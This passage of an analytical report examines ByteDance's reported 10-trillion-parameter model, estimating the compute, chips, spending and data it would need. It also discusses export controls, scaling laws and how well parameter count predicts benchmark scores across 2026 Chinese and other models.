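| Meituan's implied rate | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 187,000 | 748,000 |

The gap between the last two rows shows how much depends on keeping the chips busy. That is hard with a mixture of experts, because chips have to exchange tokens in every layer. An H100 works about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so training entirely at 8 bits could halve the number of chips needed. Post-training would add to the total. If ByteDance devoted as large a share of compute to reinforcement learning as MiniMax did for M4, the smaller run would need another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice as many as V4-Pro's entire pre-training took.

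Memory would be a minor problem for a run of this size, though it was the main obstacle when Alibaba trained M6-10T. A common training setup needs 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the calculated changes to them and running averages of those changes. That comes to 160 terabytes for 10 trillion parameters, and 27,000 H100s have more than 2,000 terabytes of memory.

### Memory and speed in use

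K3's experts average 4.25 bits per parameter. At that average, 10 trillion parameters would take up 5.3 terabytes. The same calculation gives 1.48 terabytes for K3, about 5 per cent less than its actual download size of 1.56 terabytes, so a 10-trillion-parameter model with K3's mix of number formats would need about 5.6 terabytes.

Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 40 of them could barely hold the weights. They would have almost no room for users' conversations and would also be too slow.

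A model writes one token at a time, and the chips have to read its weights from memory for each one. Ha and colleagues explain that at this stage, reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Companies therefore process many users' next tokens together and read the weights once for the whole batch. But different tokens go to different experts. If a model picks 16 of 896 experts per layer, as K3 does, and uses them evenly, a batch of 256 tokens reaches about 99 per cent of the experts, so the chips have to read nearly all 5.6 terabytes of weights at every step.

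An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second. Forty of them would take 29 milliseconds per step, which limits each user to 34 tokens per second. Sixty-four would take 18 milliseconds and raise the limit to 55, just above the 50 that Ha and colleagues treat as smooth. Real speeds would be lower, because the chips also have to read the record of each conversation.

The chips also have to exchange tokens. In a model with K3's 92 expert layers, every token travels to its chosen experts and back 92 times per step. If a step takes 18 milliseconds, each layer has about 0.2 milliseconds for the exchange, memory reads and arithmetic combined. Slow connections between servers would quickly become the bottleneck, so such models run on large groups of closely linked chips. Moonshot advises using at least 64 chips for K3. Spread over that many, the 10-trillion-parameter model's weights would take up 88 gigabytes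 on each chip. Leaving as much free memory per chip as K3 does would take about 230 chips.

### A product or a teacher

A model with 375 billion active parameters performs about 750 billion operations per token. In August, TMTPost put usage of ByteDance's Doubao models at 180 trillion tokens a day. Processing them all with the larger model would take 1.35 × 10²⁶ operations a day, more than the entire smaller pre-training run, and would need 3.9 million chips running at the assumed training speed. The true figure would be lower, because servers can reuse computation for repeated input and some of the tokens belong to video and image models. But even a tenfold saving would leave 390,000 chips, so ByteDance could hardly make this the default model for Doubao's free users.

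ByteDance could sell access at a high price for difficult tasks, or use the model mainly to train smaller ones, which needs far fewer tokens. Zhu has said that a few trillion tokens of good distilled data can improve a model quickly. Generating 5 trillion tokens with the large model would take 3.75 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the smaller pre-training run. Since no user is waiting for the output, the chips can generate it in huge, slow batches.

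The large model could also grade a smaller one's answers token by token, as Moonshot's specialist models did for K3. Grading is more efficient than writing because the large model can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. ByteDance's ban on distilling rivals' models might well allow both uses.

ByteDance would still need to run the model if it kept it internal, because reinforcement learning requires large numbers of generated answers. Running models can take as many chips as training them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators in Inner Mongolia to run models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

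### ByteDance's spending

Reports of ByteDance's capital spending for 2026 rose sharply within half a year. All of them rely on unnamed people, and all describe plans:

- In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a plan for 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion), of which 85 billion would buy AI processors, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025).
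- On 9 May 2026 Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, gave a figure of more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion). One source attributed part of the increase to dearer memory chips, which add to the bill without adding computing power.
- On 27 May Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing up to $70 billion. Deng Yongyi and Zhang Yuxin add that Bloomberg also mentioned $100 billion for 2027.

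Any of these sums would cover the training cluster. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of 123,000 H100s and an estimated capital cost of $8.4 billion, or about $68,000 per H100 equivalent. At that rate, a cluster for the smaller run would cost $1.9 billion and one for the larger run $7.4 billion. The larger cluster would cost less than a third of what ByteDance originally planned to spend in 2026, and the company could keep using the chips after training.

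By contrast, the founder of DeepSeek, a smaller developer, has said that "we simply can’t afford to train the largest models", according to Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*.

Spending $70 billion would strain even ByteDance, which earned about $50 billion in 2025. Its profit for the first half of 2026 fell to $20 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. By September it was preparing to borrow $29.6 billion from a group of banks, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). The loan makes a budget above the original 160 billion yuan more believable. It is unknown how much of the money goes to Seed rather than to recommendations, advertising and cloud customers.

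Electricity is unlikely to be a limit. If the two runs used as much power per unit of computing as the Inner Mongolian site, they would draw about 49 and 195 megawatts. China has more than 24,000 megawatts of data centre capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

### Nvidia chips and export rules

ByteDance's money is of limited use if it cannot buy the chips it wants. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for H200 exports to China with case-by-case review. The Chinese government then became the obstacle. Feng reported in May that it had not yet cleared companies to import the chip.

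Reports differ widely on how many H200s ByteDance wanted. The Financial Times reported 20,000 at about $20,000 each, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*. Reuters reported a budget of about 100 billion yuan for Nvidia chips, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*. That would buy about 700,000 H200s at the same price. The 20,000 may have been only a first order. That many H200s would finish the 50-trillion-token run in 163 days, just inside the reported schedule, but would need almost two years for 200 trillion tokens.

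ByteDance could use faster chips outside China. The January rule does not cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. TMTPost says that Seed argued about distillation again after "Blackwell chips" went into service, but it does not say how many there were or where they were located.

Washington has since tightened the rules twice. On 31 May 2026 it clarified that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary abroad, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. That restricted what ByteDance could own overseas. On 16 November the Commerce Department turned to renting. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, sets out the main provisions:

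- Suppliers need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves Chinese-headquartered companies and exceeds 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power.
- Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days from the rule's start to obtain one.
- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports.
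- Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

Earlier US rules calculate TPP by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits per operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so if the new rule uses the same formula, its threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The smaller training run would need 36 times as many. The exemption for recommendation systems covers TikTok's feed but not a language model.

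The new rule may have come too late to stop the reported run. If ByteDance began pre-training overseas in early August and needed at most six months, it would finish by early February 2027. The 90-day period could not end before mid-February, because the rule takes effect only when it appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rule would be more likely to affect post-training and later models.

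ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are already moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to four people cited in Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Nvidia has told partners in Southeast Asia it is temporarily suspending shipments.

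### Domestic chips

Zhu said on 3 December that ByteDance had pre-trained Seed-OSS, its open model of 2025, on domestic chips and would use them for larger models too. He did not name the manufacturer. The claim is plausible, especially since Meituan says it did the same with LongCat-2.0, a much bigger model. But Seed-OSS is small, with 36 billion parameters, all of them active. ByteDance trained it on 12 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The smaller 10-trillion-parameter run would need 43 times as many operations as Seed-OSS and 11 times as many as LongCat-2.0. Faults that rarely matter on a small cluster can also stop a large one every few hours.

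Two sites in Inner Mongolia give an idea of what domestic chips could do. Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's campus at Horinger for the research group Epoch AI. They calculated how much power the buildings could use from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of China's largest AI data centres, with about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

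Horinger belongs to Huawei and probably serves many customers. The other site, Bayin Ulanqab, may belong to ByteDance, though Epoch AI marks both its ownership and its use by the company as speculative. If either site did nothing else and its chips reached 40 per cent of their peak speed, training would take this long:

| Site | Capacity in H100s | Days for 50 trillion tokens | Days for 200 trillion tokens |
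|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, low estimate | 36,000 | 90 | 362 |
| Horinger, central estimate | 81,000 | 40 | 161 |
| Horinger, high estimate | 141,000 | 23 | 92 |
| Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 26 | 106 |

So China already has single sites large enough for a 10-trillion-parameter model. The 40 per cent figure is the weak point in this estimate. Bayin Ulanqab would hold about 162,000 Ascend 910Cs. At Meituan's implied rate, the smaller run would take about 139 days on those chips, and the larger one would take a year and a half.

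ByteDance also can't use all its chips as a single cluster. Accelerators in Inner Mongolia and Malaysia are too far apart to exchange tokens at every layer, and different brands need different software. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, so splitting a run is possible, but it adds to the difficulty of training.

More domestic chips are coming. Epoch AI projects that Bayin Ulanqab will reach the equivalent of 388,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2027. But Huawei's output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much available as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. The shortage affects serving most, because a chip with little fast memory holds fewer weights and conversations.

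### Training data

ByteDance's managers have given differing accounts of how short of data the company is. *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争，但追平前沿最早要到 2029 年* (Yang Liang, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Zhang Yiming told AI staff in the autumn that Seed's pre-training data set was several orders of magnitude smaller than those of leading rivals. In The Paper's account of the same remarks, reprinted by Yicai, he said only that it was still smaller. Zhu, citing industry speculation, said in December that the leading labs had several times as much data as Chinese companies, perhaps close to 200 trillion tokens, at least half of it synthetic (generated by AI models).

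"Several orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold, so if rivals have 200 trillion tokens, Seed would have no more than 2 trillion, a sixth of what it used for Seed-OSS alone. Zhu's version is easier to believe. Two hundred trillion is about six times the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Zhang may have been speaking loosely or about one kind of data, or his words may have changed in the retelling.

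The figure of 200 trillion tokens is itself doubtful. A model trained on that many tokens with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could have at most 83 billion active parameters, fewer than K3 has. Some of the Claude models Kaplan described may be that small, but Nesov estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models were trained on only 27 trillion tokens. Perhaps only a few labs train on 200 trillion tokens, or labs do so only for their largest models.

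ByteDance would still have trouble gathering 200 trillion tokens of training data. That would be two-thirds of all the good public text written by people, which Epoch AI has estimated at about 300 trillion tokens, according to TMTPost. Zhu said Seed was spending heavily on its own data pipeline and on buying data lawfully, because a larger model is worthwhile only with much more high-quality data.

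Synthetic data can fill part of the gap, but generating it uses the same scarce chips. Zhu estimated that producing 100 trillion synthetic tokens might require generating 1,000 trillion. With a model of K3's size, that would take about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice as many as the smaller pre-training run. A model with 13 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V4-Flash, could do it with an eighth as many operations, though its text would probably be worse. Because ByteDance refuses to train on its rivals' outputs, it has to generate all of this data itself.

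## What parameter count predicts about capability

Adding parameters usually improves a language model if nothing else changes, most clearly by helping it recall more rare facts. But models from different companies differ in much more than size. In August 2026 an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters scored 52 on an index of general ability, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, about sixty times as large, scored 53.

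### Scaling laws for dense models

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), whose paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* introduced a model called Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 dense models and fitted a formula for the loss, or prediction error:

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited data. Doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by 21 per cent, and doubling the tokens cuts the data penalty by 18 per cent.

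A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as Kimi K3, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as many as Kimi K2, would have a size penalty of 0.024 and a data penalty of 0.083. Increasing the model to 10 trillion parameters would lower the loss by about 0.008, and even an infinitely large model would lower it by only 0.024. Doubling the training tokens instead would lower it by about 0.015.

The result depends on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed DeepMind's data from a chart and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. Their own estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The two sets of constants give these reductions in loss:

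| Change to the model | Original constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion parameters instead of 2.8 trillion | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 31 trillion tokens instead of 15.5 trillion | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 55 trillion tokens instead of 15.5 trillion | 0.025 | 0.012 |

With the newer constants, the larger model gains slightly more than the one with twice the data, but it needs 3.6 times as much training compute, while doubling the data only doubles the compute. The last row uses the same compute as the first. Under either set of constants, a lab that can find 55 trillion good tokens does better to spend the compute on them.

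These figures only illustrate the trade-off. DeepMind's largest test model had about 16 billion parameters, so a 10-trillion-parameter model would be some 600 times larger than any in the data. Loss also depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Moonshot's small experiments for K2 reached a loss of 1.5, below the supposed minimum in both versions of the formula.

The formula also doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model. If K3's active parameters grew from 104 billion to 375 billion, the original constants would give a gain of 0.026, three times the gain calculated from total parameters.

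### Adding experts at fixed compute

In Moonshot's small-scale experiments for K2, increasing the total number of experts saved compute. Every model used eight experts per token. *Kimi K2* defines sparsity as the ratio of total experts to active ones. A sparsity of 48 cut compute by a factor of 1.69 compared with a sparsity of 8, 1.39 compared with 16, and 1.15 compared with 32.

The ratios between these figures show that going from 8 to 16 cuts compute by a factor of about 1.22, and going from 16 to 32 cuts it by about 1.21. Each doubling of the experts saves roughly a sixth of the compute. The saving hardly shrinks in this range, but each doubling needs more extra memory than the last, because the first adds 64 experts to every layer and the second adds 128.

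Moonshot also tried a sparsity of 64 but settled on 48 for K2. If the same trend continued, growing a model from 2.8 to 10 trillion parameters without using more of them per token would reduce compute by a factor of about 1.4. That is a modest reduction for a model that needs 3.6 times as much memory. The estimate is also a long extrapolation, since the experiments used around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations and K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴.

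Larger experiments suggest that the advantage over dense models may grow with scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) of Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The compute advantage of a mixture of experts grew as the share of active experts fell and the training budget rose. They then trained a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The two performed about equally well, but the mixture of experts needed less than a seventh of the compute.

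*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a similar comparison at a larger scale. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (its models are unrelated to Moonshot's K2) trained a dense model of 35 billion parameters and a sparse one of 37 billion on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model uses 4.7 billion parameters per token, about a seventh as many as the dense model, but it matched the dense model or came within a few points on every test the team ran.

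The two models had similar total parameter counts and similar results, even though the sparse model did one-seventh of the arithmetic. This suggests that total parameters can matter more than active ones. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of experts, because the sparse model also had a new form of attention.

Reasoning may benefit less than memorised knowledge from a higher total parameter count. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, varied total parameters, active parameters and the number of chosen experts while holding the training budget fixed. Scores on tests of memorised knowledge kept improving as total parameters rose. Reasoning improved only up to a point and then could get worse, even as training loss kept falling. Among models with the same loss, those that did more arithmetic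 per token reasoned better. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking did not change the pattern. Google's Switch-C, which did very little arithmetic per token, had shown a similar weakness in 2021.

### Parameters and stored knowledge

Parameter count predicts factual knowledge more directly than it predicts other abilities. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, K3 could store 5.6 trillion bits, or 0.7 terabytes, and a 10-trillion-parameter model could store 2.5 terabytes. K3 has 400 times as many parameters as Allen-Zhu and Li estimated would be enough for English Wikipedia and textbooks, so it has plenty of room for ordinary reference knowledge.

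Extra capacity matters for facts that few texts mention, but those are also the hardest to learn. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, a dense model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent of those with about ten thousand. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to close the gap through size alone.

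Li's 2026 test of obscure facts gives a more recent estimate of how size affects scores. Scores rose by an average of 15.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in total parameters, so going from 2.8 to 10 trillion should add about nine points, a substantial gain on a test of rare knowledge. A particular model could gain more or less than that, because about a third of the variation among mixture-of-experts models had other causes.

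The way a lab prepares its data is one of those causes. While developing K2, Moonshot trained an early version on encyclopaedia text in three ways and tested each with SimpleQA's short factual questions:

| Training text | Times the model read it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten different rewritten versions | 1 each | 28.9% |

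Moonshot had another language model do the rewriting and checked that the meaning stayed the same. Recall rose by five points with no added parameters. Varied wording seems to help a model learn a fact instead of one particular sentence. Moonshot rewrote each of its other large collections at most twice, and it still considered synthetic data at larger scale an open research problem.

### The 2026 models compared on the same date

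On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index, with updated models for grading answers, and scores rose slightly. This probably explains why K3 rose from 57 points in July to 60, so a fair comparison should use scores from the same version.

Willison (2026) listed three more scores on 17 August, so scores from the same month can be compared. There is no known August score for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro on this index, but Seed appears in Arena's ranking for web-page programming. IT Home published that ranking's results for 27 July to 2 August.

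| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Intelligence Index, August | Arena web-page score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 60 | 1676 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 58 | 1668 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 53 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | – | 53 | 1586 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | – | 1577 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | – | 52 | – |
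| Seed 2.1 Pro (preview) | undisclosed | undisclosed | – | 1527 |

The two largest models have the best scores in both columns, and no smaller model beats a larger one, but differences in parameter count don't predict how far apart the scores are. V4-Pro has 59 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B and scores one point higher, while K3 has only 1.7 times as many as V4-Pro and scores seven points higher. If parameter count were the main cause of these gaps, the first should be far wider than the second.

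Scores also stop following parameter count when other models are included. On the same Arena ranking, Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot's trillion-parameter K2 series, ranked 26th with no more than 1516 points. V4-Flash, with less than a third as many parameters, scored at least 60 points higher. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed K2.6 at 54 points and the larger V4-Pro at 52 on an earlier version of the index. A copy of another old version, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, lists Qwen3.6-27B at 37 and the trillion-parameter Ling-2.6-1T at 34.

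People hardly notice the differences between the largest Chinese models in ordinary conversation. On Arena's general ranking in early August, Qwen3.8-Max had 1496 points and K3 had 1485, each with a margin of error of 10. By late November, K3 had 1488, Qwen3.8-Max 1484 and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 1483, while Google's leading model had 1527. IT Home cautions that these votes measure users' preferences, not absolute ability.

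### The claim that Seed ranked 21st

Coverage of the 10-trillion-parameter model also mentioned Seed's weak ranking. On 7 August, Leiphone's *赌注十万亿* reported that Seed 2.1 Pro ranked only 21st worldwide in Artificial Analysis' latest list of language models, far below other Chinese models. A week later, TMTPost repeated the position without naming the list.

The figure almost certainly comes from Arena's ranking for web pages. Leiphone put K3 second, Qwen3.8-Max fourth, GLM-5.2 seventh and V4-Flash eighth, the same places they have in IT Home's table. On the Intelligence Index, by contrast, K3 was third at its release, according to Taboga, and Qwen3.8-Max was fifth in August. Seed was 19th in IT Home's table, so it had probably fallen two places by the time Leiphone checked.

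Seed ranked 21st for building web pages, which is a much narrower result than ranking 21st among all language models. It also ranked above some Chinese rivals, including Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, Tencent's Hy3, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

Seed's fall in rank also makes its decline look steeper than it was. A preview of Seed 2.1 Pro was earlier eighth on the same ranking with 1539 points, according to DataNorth's *ByteDance releases Seed 2.1 Pro and Seed 2.1 Turbo*. By early August it had lost 12 points and eleven places, mainly because stronger models had joined the ranking.

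ByteDance reported leading results for Seed 2.1 Pro on several programming and agent tests, but it has not published the model's parameter count. The model's rank therefore cannot show that Seed fell behind because its model was too small.

### Other differences between the models

K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have the most total parameters and the most active parameters in the comparison, so their lead could come from either. Two newer models allow a partial test. MiniMax M4 matches Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index with 66 billion active parameters. If K3.1 Pro kept K3's design, it has about as many total parameters as M4 but uses more than 1.5 times as many on each token. However, the two companies trained their models differently, which may explain M4's result.

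Models of medium size show how little either count can explain. The model card Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B*, from a South Korean developer, includes the following results for Humanity's Last Exam without tools and for GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 310 billion | 15 billion | 24.3 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32.3 | 88.9 |
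| Solar Open2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 28.8 | 86.3 |
| Command A+ | 218 billion | 25 billion | 11.4 | 75.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 128 billion | 12.8 | 77.5 |
| Solar Open | 102 billion | 12 billion | 11.5 | 66.2 |

The four largest models differ in size by a factor of only 1.4, but their scores on Humanity's Last Exam differ by a factor of almost three. Of those four, Command A+ has the most active parameters and the lowest score. Mistral Medium 3.5 has about ten times as many active parameters as V4-Flash and does much worse on both tests.

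More training data may explain part of V4-Flash's lead over Solar Open2, since DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens and Upstage about 12 trillion. Without token counts for K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, outsiders can't check whether training data also explains differences between the largest models.

Post-training changes a model's scores without changing its parameter count. Further training added 22 points to Qwen3.8-Max's score on Arena's web-page ranking, nearly three times the eight-point gap between it and K3 in early August.

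Distillation makes small models' scores especially hard to interpret, because a small model can owe part of its ability to a much larger teacher. Alibaba used its larger Qwen3 models to train the smaller ones in 2025. If it did the same with Qwen3.8-27B, that model's 52 points are evidence that a lab can run such abilities cheaply once it has them, but not that Alibaba could have produced them without a large model. Employees told Leiphone that people inside ByteDance see its refusal to distil rivals' models as one reason Seed lags.

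The time a model spends thinking can matter as much as any of these. Willison describes an Artificial Analysis chart in which the July version of V4-Flash, at its highest effort setting, scored 50 for about 3 cents per task. K3 at its lowest setting scored about the same or lower and cost ten times as much. K3 had scored 57 at full effort in July, so the setting alone accounts for a difference of around seven points, as large as the August gap between K3 and V4-Pro. Willison found that Qwen3.8-27B also thinks for a very long time by default, which probably helps it keep up with much larger models.

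Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current index, version 5.0.1, as a combination of nine tests covering knowledge work, programming, science and general knowledge. Averaging these tests can hide the effect of size if size helps mainly with rare facts and post-training helps mainly with office work and code.

### Algorithmic progress and smaller models

Better methods can let a model match a much larger one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues placed models and benchmarks from many years on one scale and estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year.

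At that rate, eight or nine months of algorithmic progress is equivalent to the 3.6-fold increase in compute from enlarging K3 to 10 trillion parameters with the same proportions and data. If the larger model used no more parameters per token than K3, its estimated 1.4-fold saving in compute would equal little more than two months of progress. A very large model that takes half a year to pre-train could therefore compete at release with smaller models trained using better methods.

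Kaplan's December 2026 essay, written from inside a leading lab, supports this view by crediting algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. But it also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Labs need a lot of it to discover better algorithms, even if the model they release takes fairly little compute to train.

*K2-Horizon* shows that a smaller lab with good methods can build a competitive model. Its largest model has 379 billion parameters and uses 23.6 billion of them per token. Pre-training on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifth of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The model came first or second on most of the programming and agent tests when the team compared it with four other open models, including GLM-5.2, which has twice as many parameters. It scored 65.3 on Toolathlon Verified, compared with 72.5 for Qwen3.8-Max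 in Alibaba's own tests.

The smaller model fell behind on Humanity's Last Exam and the physics test CritPt, which the team calls the model's main gap. That fits the idea that size matters most for specialised knowledge, but data or post-training could also be responsible, since the team concentrated on agents.

About 10 trillion of the tokens prepared for the K2-Horizon series were synthetic, so its results don't clearly show that a small model can succeed without large ones. They do cast doubt on one of Leiphone's arguments against distillation. Leiphone cites Meta research in which one synthetic example in a thousand was enough to cause model collapse, a loss of ability in which rare patterns tend to disappear first. The K2 Team used far more synthetic text and still trained competitive models. The danger probably depends on how a lab generates, checks and mixes the text.

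Some new designs increase computation without adding parameters. In October 2025, researchers in Seed Edge, a ByteDance group for long-term research, published Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The accompanying paper, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), describes versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many tests. In controlled experiments, repeating the layers made the model better at combining what it knew but did not let it store more knowledge. Deng Yongyi and Zhang Yuxin note later reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a similar architecture. If large labs adopt this design, parameter count will be an even poorer guide to how much arithmetic a model does.

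However, the gains from algorithmic progress depend partly on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations on small models and could explain only a small part of the efficiency gains reported by earlier studies. Most of the gain they could explain came from the change to transformers, whose advantage over the previous design grows with compute. A lab that trains only small models may therefore miss much of the benefit of better algorithms.

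### Rare signals and the case for size

Average loss is a poor test of Zhu Wenjia's argument that a larger model would catch rare but valuable signals in the training data. Going from 2.8 to 10 trillion parameters is predicted to lower the loss by 0.008. If that improvement were spread evenly, the typical probability of the correct token would rise by less than 1 per cent. If it all fell on one token in a hundred, the probability of each of those tokens would rise to about 2.3 times its former value. When those tokens contain the decisive step in a proof or an obscure fact about a drug, users could notice a large difference even though the average loss barely changes.

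Nobody has shown that the gain from 10 trillion parameters would be concentrated in this way. Tests of factual recall support Zhu's view for knowledge, since larger models recall more of the facts that appear in few documents. The evidence is weaker for rare methods of reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that adding idle experts may do little to improve these, and that ByteDance would also need to increase the active parameters.

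A larger model can also partly make up for a shortage of data. With DeepMind's original constants, a dense 10-trillion-parameter model needs 11 trillion training tokens to match the loss of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained on 15.5 trillion. With the re-estimated constants, it needs only 8.3 trillion. However, training the larger model still takes between 1.9 and 2.5 times as many operations. ByteDance has a bigger chip budget than most Chinese labs and says it lacks data, so this trade-off might suit it.

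According to Deng and Zhang, Zhu wants both model size and data to grow and does not see size as a substitute for data. The formula partly supports this view. For a dense model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, the data penalty is more than five times the size penalty with the original constants and about twice the size penalty with the newer ones. Adding more good data would therefore lower the loss more than increasing the model's size by the same proportion.
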